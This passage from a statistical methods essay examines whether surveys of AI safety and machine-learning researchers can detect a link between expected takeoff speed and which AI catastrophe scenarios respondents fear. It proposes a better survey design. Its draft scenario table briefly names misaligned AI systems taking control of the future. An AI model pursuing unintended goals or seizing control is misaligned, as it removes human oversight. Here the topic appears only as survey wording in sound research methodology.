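| AI Impacts 2023, intelligence explosion question and risk scenarios | About 145 | 0.23 |
| AI Impacts 2023, all three takeoff questions combined | About 425 | 0.14 |

Researchers have published few correlations between beliefs of this kind. Two examples are the −0.25 among safety leaders and Field's −0.23 between familiarity with an idea and scepticism about risk. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 takes 124 people, 0.2 takes 194 and 0.1 takes 783. If takeoff beliefs are correlated with worries about risk about as strongly as those other beliefs seem to be, only the AI Impacts data come close to being large enough.

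Statistically significant correlations in small samples also tend to be exaggerated. With 59 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.15, the survey would have only about a 20% chance of a significant result, and any such result would overstate the correlation by at least 70%.

Failing to find a link is weak evidence that there isn't one. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* (Shieh, 2021) develops tests of whether a correlation lies within a range chosen in advance. A simple version checks whether a 90% confidence interval fits entirely inside that range. Shieh finds faults in this version, but it gives a rough idea of the sample size needed. For a range of −0.2 to +0.2, a survey of 59 people would fail the check even if it found a correlation of exactly zero. If the true correlation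 is zero, a survey needs about 212 people for an 80% chance of passing.

### Noisy answers

All these figures assume that people's answers measure their beliefs perfectly. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects stable differences between people, and the rest is noise. Researchers can estimate it by asking the same people twice. For example, in *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, Merk, Schlotz and Falter (2017) gave 72 students a questionnaire about values at work twice, about 15 weeks apart. The published results of the takeoff and risk surveys don't include reliability estimates.

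I would expect a lot of noise, because the 2020 respondents had little confidence in their own answers and small changes in wording can have large effects. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Sandkühler and colleagues asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of human-level AI, and the other half how likely it was within fixed numbers of years. Answers to the first version put the 50% point 17 years away, while answers to the second put it 34 years away. To correct for timelines in that data, an analyst would have to compare people who saw the same version.

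Noise shrinks a correlation by a predictable amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one answer × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is 0.4 and both answers have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.2. Detecting it takes 194 people instead of 47. With answers this noisy, every threshold in the table doubles, so the survey of 59 leaders could reliably detect only a true correlation of 0.72 or more.

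Asking several similar questions is an easy remedy. If three questions each have a reliability of 0.5 and their errors are independent, their average has a reliability of 0.75. With three questions on takeoff and three on risk, the true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.3, and 85 people would be enough to detect it. AI Impacts has three takeoff questions, but each respondent saw only one.

### Splitting people into groups

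If the summit organisers' dividing line of 2032 splits the 59 leaders into groups of 29 and 30, the smallest difference they could reliably detect is

2.80 × √(1/29 + 1/30) ≈ 0.73 standard deviations.

If individual answers about misalignment had a standard deviation of 1 point on the five-point scale, the groups' averages would have to differ by about 0.7 points for samples of this size to show a difference.

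Splitting respondents into two groups also wastes information, because someone who says 2033 counts the same as someone who says 2045. If the answers follow a bell curve, splitting at the median loses about a third of the information, so splitting 59 people gives about as much information as using the exact dates from 38.

The choice of dividing line matters too. The median date was 2033, which makes 2032 a natural place to divide people, but 2030 or 2035 would also have been reasonable. Suppose an analyst tries five cut-offs and reports the one with the largest gap. Even if dates and priorities are unrelated, the chance of finding a "significant" gap could be as high as 23% instead of 5%. (It would be lower in practice, because the groups overlap from one cut-off to the next.)

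Testing many scenarios creates the same problem. Respondents give five separate answers to AI Impacts' three takeoff questions, and there are eleven risk scenarios, so an analyst could calculate 55 correlations. Even if no real links existed, two or three of these would be statistically significant on average. An analyst who reported only those would make chance results look like evidence of a link, for example between expecting a slow takeoff and worrying about engineered viruses.

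The Holm correction guards against false positives from running many tests. With eleven tests, the strongest result needs a p-value of at most 0.05 ÷ 11, the next strongest 0.05 ÷ 10, and so on. In a sample of 145 people, the correction raises the smallest detectable correlation for the strongest result from 0.23 to about 0.30.

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found a few characteristics that predicted the timelines of machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019, including having studied in Asia as an undergraduate. None would have survived the Holm correction for multiple comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites the results to mention this. A pattern that fails the correction may still be real. The 2016 survey had also found a link between studying in Asia and timelines, and Sandkühler and colleagues found it again in 2023, which is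 more convincing than a corrected result from a single sample would be.

### Shares that add up to 100%

Shares of risk, like those in the 2020 survey, need careful handling. If each person divides exactly 100% among k scenarios, the total never varies. The variances of the shares and the covariances between them must therefore add up to zero. If every share varies equally,

k × variance + k × (k − 1) × average covariance = 0,

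so the average correlation between two shares is −1 ÷ (k − 1). With six options it is −0.2, even if people's underlying worries are unrelated.

So the natural baseline for the 2020 survey's "weak correlations" is about −0.2, and a correlation of zero would be slight evidence that two worries go together. With 75 people, though, it is hard to tell −0.2 from zero. The constraint was also loose, because some scenarios overlapped and respondents were told to leave some blank.

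The same arithmetic affects tests of whether the shares correlate with expected takeoff speed. Merk and colleagues point out that when people rank statements in a questionnaire, the covariances between their scores and any outside measure must add up to zero. If expecting a slow takeoff has a correlation of −0.4 with the share for "Superintelligence", and all six shares vary equally, the other five correlations must add up to +0.4, an average of 0.08 each. Detecting a correlation of 0.08 takes more than 1,200 people. An analyst who tests each scenario in turn would probably find a significant correlation only for "Superintelligence", and might wrongly conclude that people who expect a slow takeoff don't give more weight to any other scenario.

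The opposite mistake is also easy to make. A researcher might give "Superintelligence" 40% and each of the other five options 12%, then come to doubt fast takeoff and lower "Superintelligence" to 10%. If she scales up the other five equally, each rises to 18%. Although she has learned nothing about war, her weight on it has gone up by half.

Ratios avoid this problem. In the example, she gives war and influence-seeking AIs equal weight both before and after.

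### How joining the field can create a link

People choose to work on AI safety for particular reasons, and this selection alone can make unrelated beliefs look negatively correlated. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits students for academic ability, sporting ability or both. Even if the two abilities are unrelated among applicants, they will be negatively correlated among students, because any student who is bad at sport must have been admitted for academic ability.

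In a hypothetical group of 100,000 people who might work on AI safety, one in five expects a fast takeoff and one in five fears concentrated power, and the two beliefs are unrelated. Either belief is reason enough to join the field, and holding both doesn't make someone more likely to join.

| Takeoff expected | Fears concentrated power? | People | Chance of joining | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
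| Fast | Yes | 4,000 | 10% | 400 |
| Fast | No | 16,000 | 10% | 1,600 |
| Slow | Yes | 16,000 | 10% | 1,600 |
| Slow | No | 64,000 | 1% | 640 |

In the whole population, 20% of each takeoff group fears concentrated power. Among members, 20% of those who expect a fast takeoff fear it, compared with 71% of those who expect a slow one. In this group, the correlation between expecting a fast takeoff and fearing concentrated power is about −0.51, so a survey of 59 members would probably detect it. The result would match the prediction even though nobody's view of takeoff had affected what they feared.

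How much selection distorts the result depends on how the reasons for joining combine. If each belief made people ten times as likely to join, so that everyone with both beliefs joined, 71% of both groups of members would fear concentrated power and the false link would disappear. The truth is probably in between. For instance, if 30% of people with both beliefs joined, the figures would be 43% and 71%.

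Weak selection causes much less bias. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) reports simulated studies of about half a million volunteers in which a genetic score had no link with an outcome in the population. Both the outcome and a trait associated with the score affected who took part. Even with the strongest selection simulated, the false association was under 0.01 standard deviations. But the samples were so large that in the worst cases none of the 100 confidence intervals included the true value of zero. More respondents would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

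Munafò and colleagues also found what looks like a real example in a British study of families. A genetic score for smoking was associated with mothers' education in a selected group of about 800, but not among the roughly 7,000 participants in the full study who had the necessary data. Selection into AI safety is probably much stronger than selection into a health study, since most people who could work on AI safety never do.

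It would be useful to test the prediction on machine-learning researchers as well, since they don't usually choose their field because of what they think about AI catastrophe.

### People who don't answer

Non-response is another form of selection. Sandkühler and colleagues compared 369 people who answered the 2023 survey with 589 who didn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also found that respondents were more likely to be academics.

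An analyst could give each industry respondent a weight of about 1.6 and see whether the correlation between expected takeoff speed and worries about risks changes. Weighting helps if that correlation differs between academic and industry researchers. It can't correct for beliefs that affect who responds, because nobody knows what the non-respondents believe.

Surveys of safety researchers reach a large part of a small field. Of the 135 people invited to the 2020 survey, 75 responded. If those 75 were a random sample and we cared only about the 135, the margin of error would be about a third smaller than the usual one. But the 75 chose to answer, so they may differ from the other 60. If the correlation were 0.4 among the 75 and zero among the other 60, it would be only about 0.22 for the whole group.

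### Shared influences and reversed causes

General outlook and familiarity with the arguments could each influence both people's views on takeoff and their worries. Suppose a belief that the world changes slowly has a correlation of 0.5 with both expecting a slow takeoff and giving misalignment less weight. Those two views will then have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, even if neither affects the other. The links found in these surveys are about that large.

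Adjusting for people's outlook removes only part of a false correlation if the survey measures outlook with noise. In this example, if the question about outlook has a reliability of 0.5, adjusting for the answers leaves a correlation of 0.14, when the correct figure is zero. This differs from the usual effect of noise, which is to hide real correlations.

A person's research topic can also shape their view of takeoff. Someone who studies institutions for years, for example, may come to expect gradual change.

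Comparing governance researchers only with one another would solve this if people's field shapes both their takeoff views and their worries. But if their takeoff views and worries led them to choose governance, the comparison would repeat the university problem on a smaller scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes how ignoring a shared cause can bias a result, and so can adjusting for a shared effect. A person's field may well be both, so an analyst should report the correlation with and without adjusting for field.

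In principle, an experiment would settle the direction of causation. Researchers could give half the respondents an essay arguing for a slow takeoff and see whether their mix of worries changed. But one essay won't change an expert's mind much. If it moved takeoff beliefs by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of takeoff belief moved the mix by 0.3 standard deviations, the mix would shift by only 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting that would take nearly 4,000 people, more than have answered any AI Impacts survey.

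### A study that could answer the question

A better survey would start by separating takeoff from timelines. Respondents would estimate when AI will be able to do nearly all AI research without human help. They would also estimate how long it will take from then until AI is far better than the best humans at every intellectual task, dividing 100 points among "under a month", "a month to a year", "one to ten years", "more than ten years" and "never". Finally, they would estimate how many rival projects will have similar systems during that period.

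The risk scenarios would leave out speed and have no time limit. They could look like this:

| Scenario | Wording |
|---|---|
| One misaligned system | One AI system with goals its developers did not intend takes control of the future |
| Many misaligned systems | Many AI systems with such goals take control of the future between them |
| Structural risk | Competition pushes people to hand over decisions to AI until they permanently lose control, though each system does what its owner asks |
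| War | AI causes or worsens a war that ends in catastrophe |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe outside a war |
| AI-enabled human takeover | A person or small group uses obedient AI to seize or entrench power permanently |

Respondents would first estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. On a separate page, they would assume that one had happened and divide 100% among the six scenarios and "other". They would need an instruction for cases that fit two scenarios, such as a war provoked by misaligned systems. Testing the wording in interviews would show whether people understood it the same way.

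The researchers would then register one main test before collecting answers. For example, they might predict that the longer a takeoff people expect, the higher their ratio of structural risk and war to the two misalignment scenarios. They would also decide in advance how to handle shares of zero, which make some ratios impossible to calculate. All other analyses would be exploratory. The researchers could still depart from their plan. Zhang and colleagues used a newer method than planned to combine forecasts, but they explained why and also reported results from the planned method.

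About 250 respondents would be enough to detect an observed correlation of 0.18, or to show fairly convincingly that there is little or no link. At the 2020 survey's response rate, getting that many respondents would mean inviting about 450 people, more than three times as many as that survey invited.

AI Impacts could collect much of this evidence without recruiting more people. If it had given the risk scenarios to everyone who answered the intelligence explosion question in 2023, up to 299 people would have answered both, and the smallest detectable correlation would have fallen from 0.23 to 0.16. Asking safety researchers and machine-learning researchers the same questions would also help show whether selection explains the link. If the link appeared only among safety researchers, a likely explanation would be how people join the field. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19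 disease risk and severity* describes a web tool that estimates how strong selection would have to be to produce a link alone.

Surveying the same people again would give some evidence about cause and effect, but the first round would have to be very large. Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They got 84 replies and could match only 49 people's forecasts to their earlier ones. That group's combined date for a 50% chance of human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the 14-year change was not statistically significant in such a small sample. At that rate, ending up with 194 matched people would require about 1,400 in the first round. Shortening the gap between rounds and paying people for each one would probably keep more of them in the study.

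With three or more survey rounds, researchers could see whether views on takeoff or worries about risk tend to change first. It would be much more plausible that takeoff beliefs shape worries if people who came to expect a slower takeoff gave more weight to structural risk a year later, while people whose worries changed first did not later change their view of takeoff.
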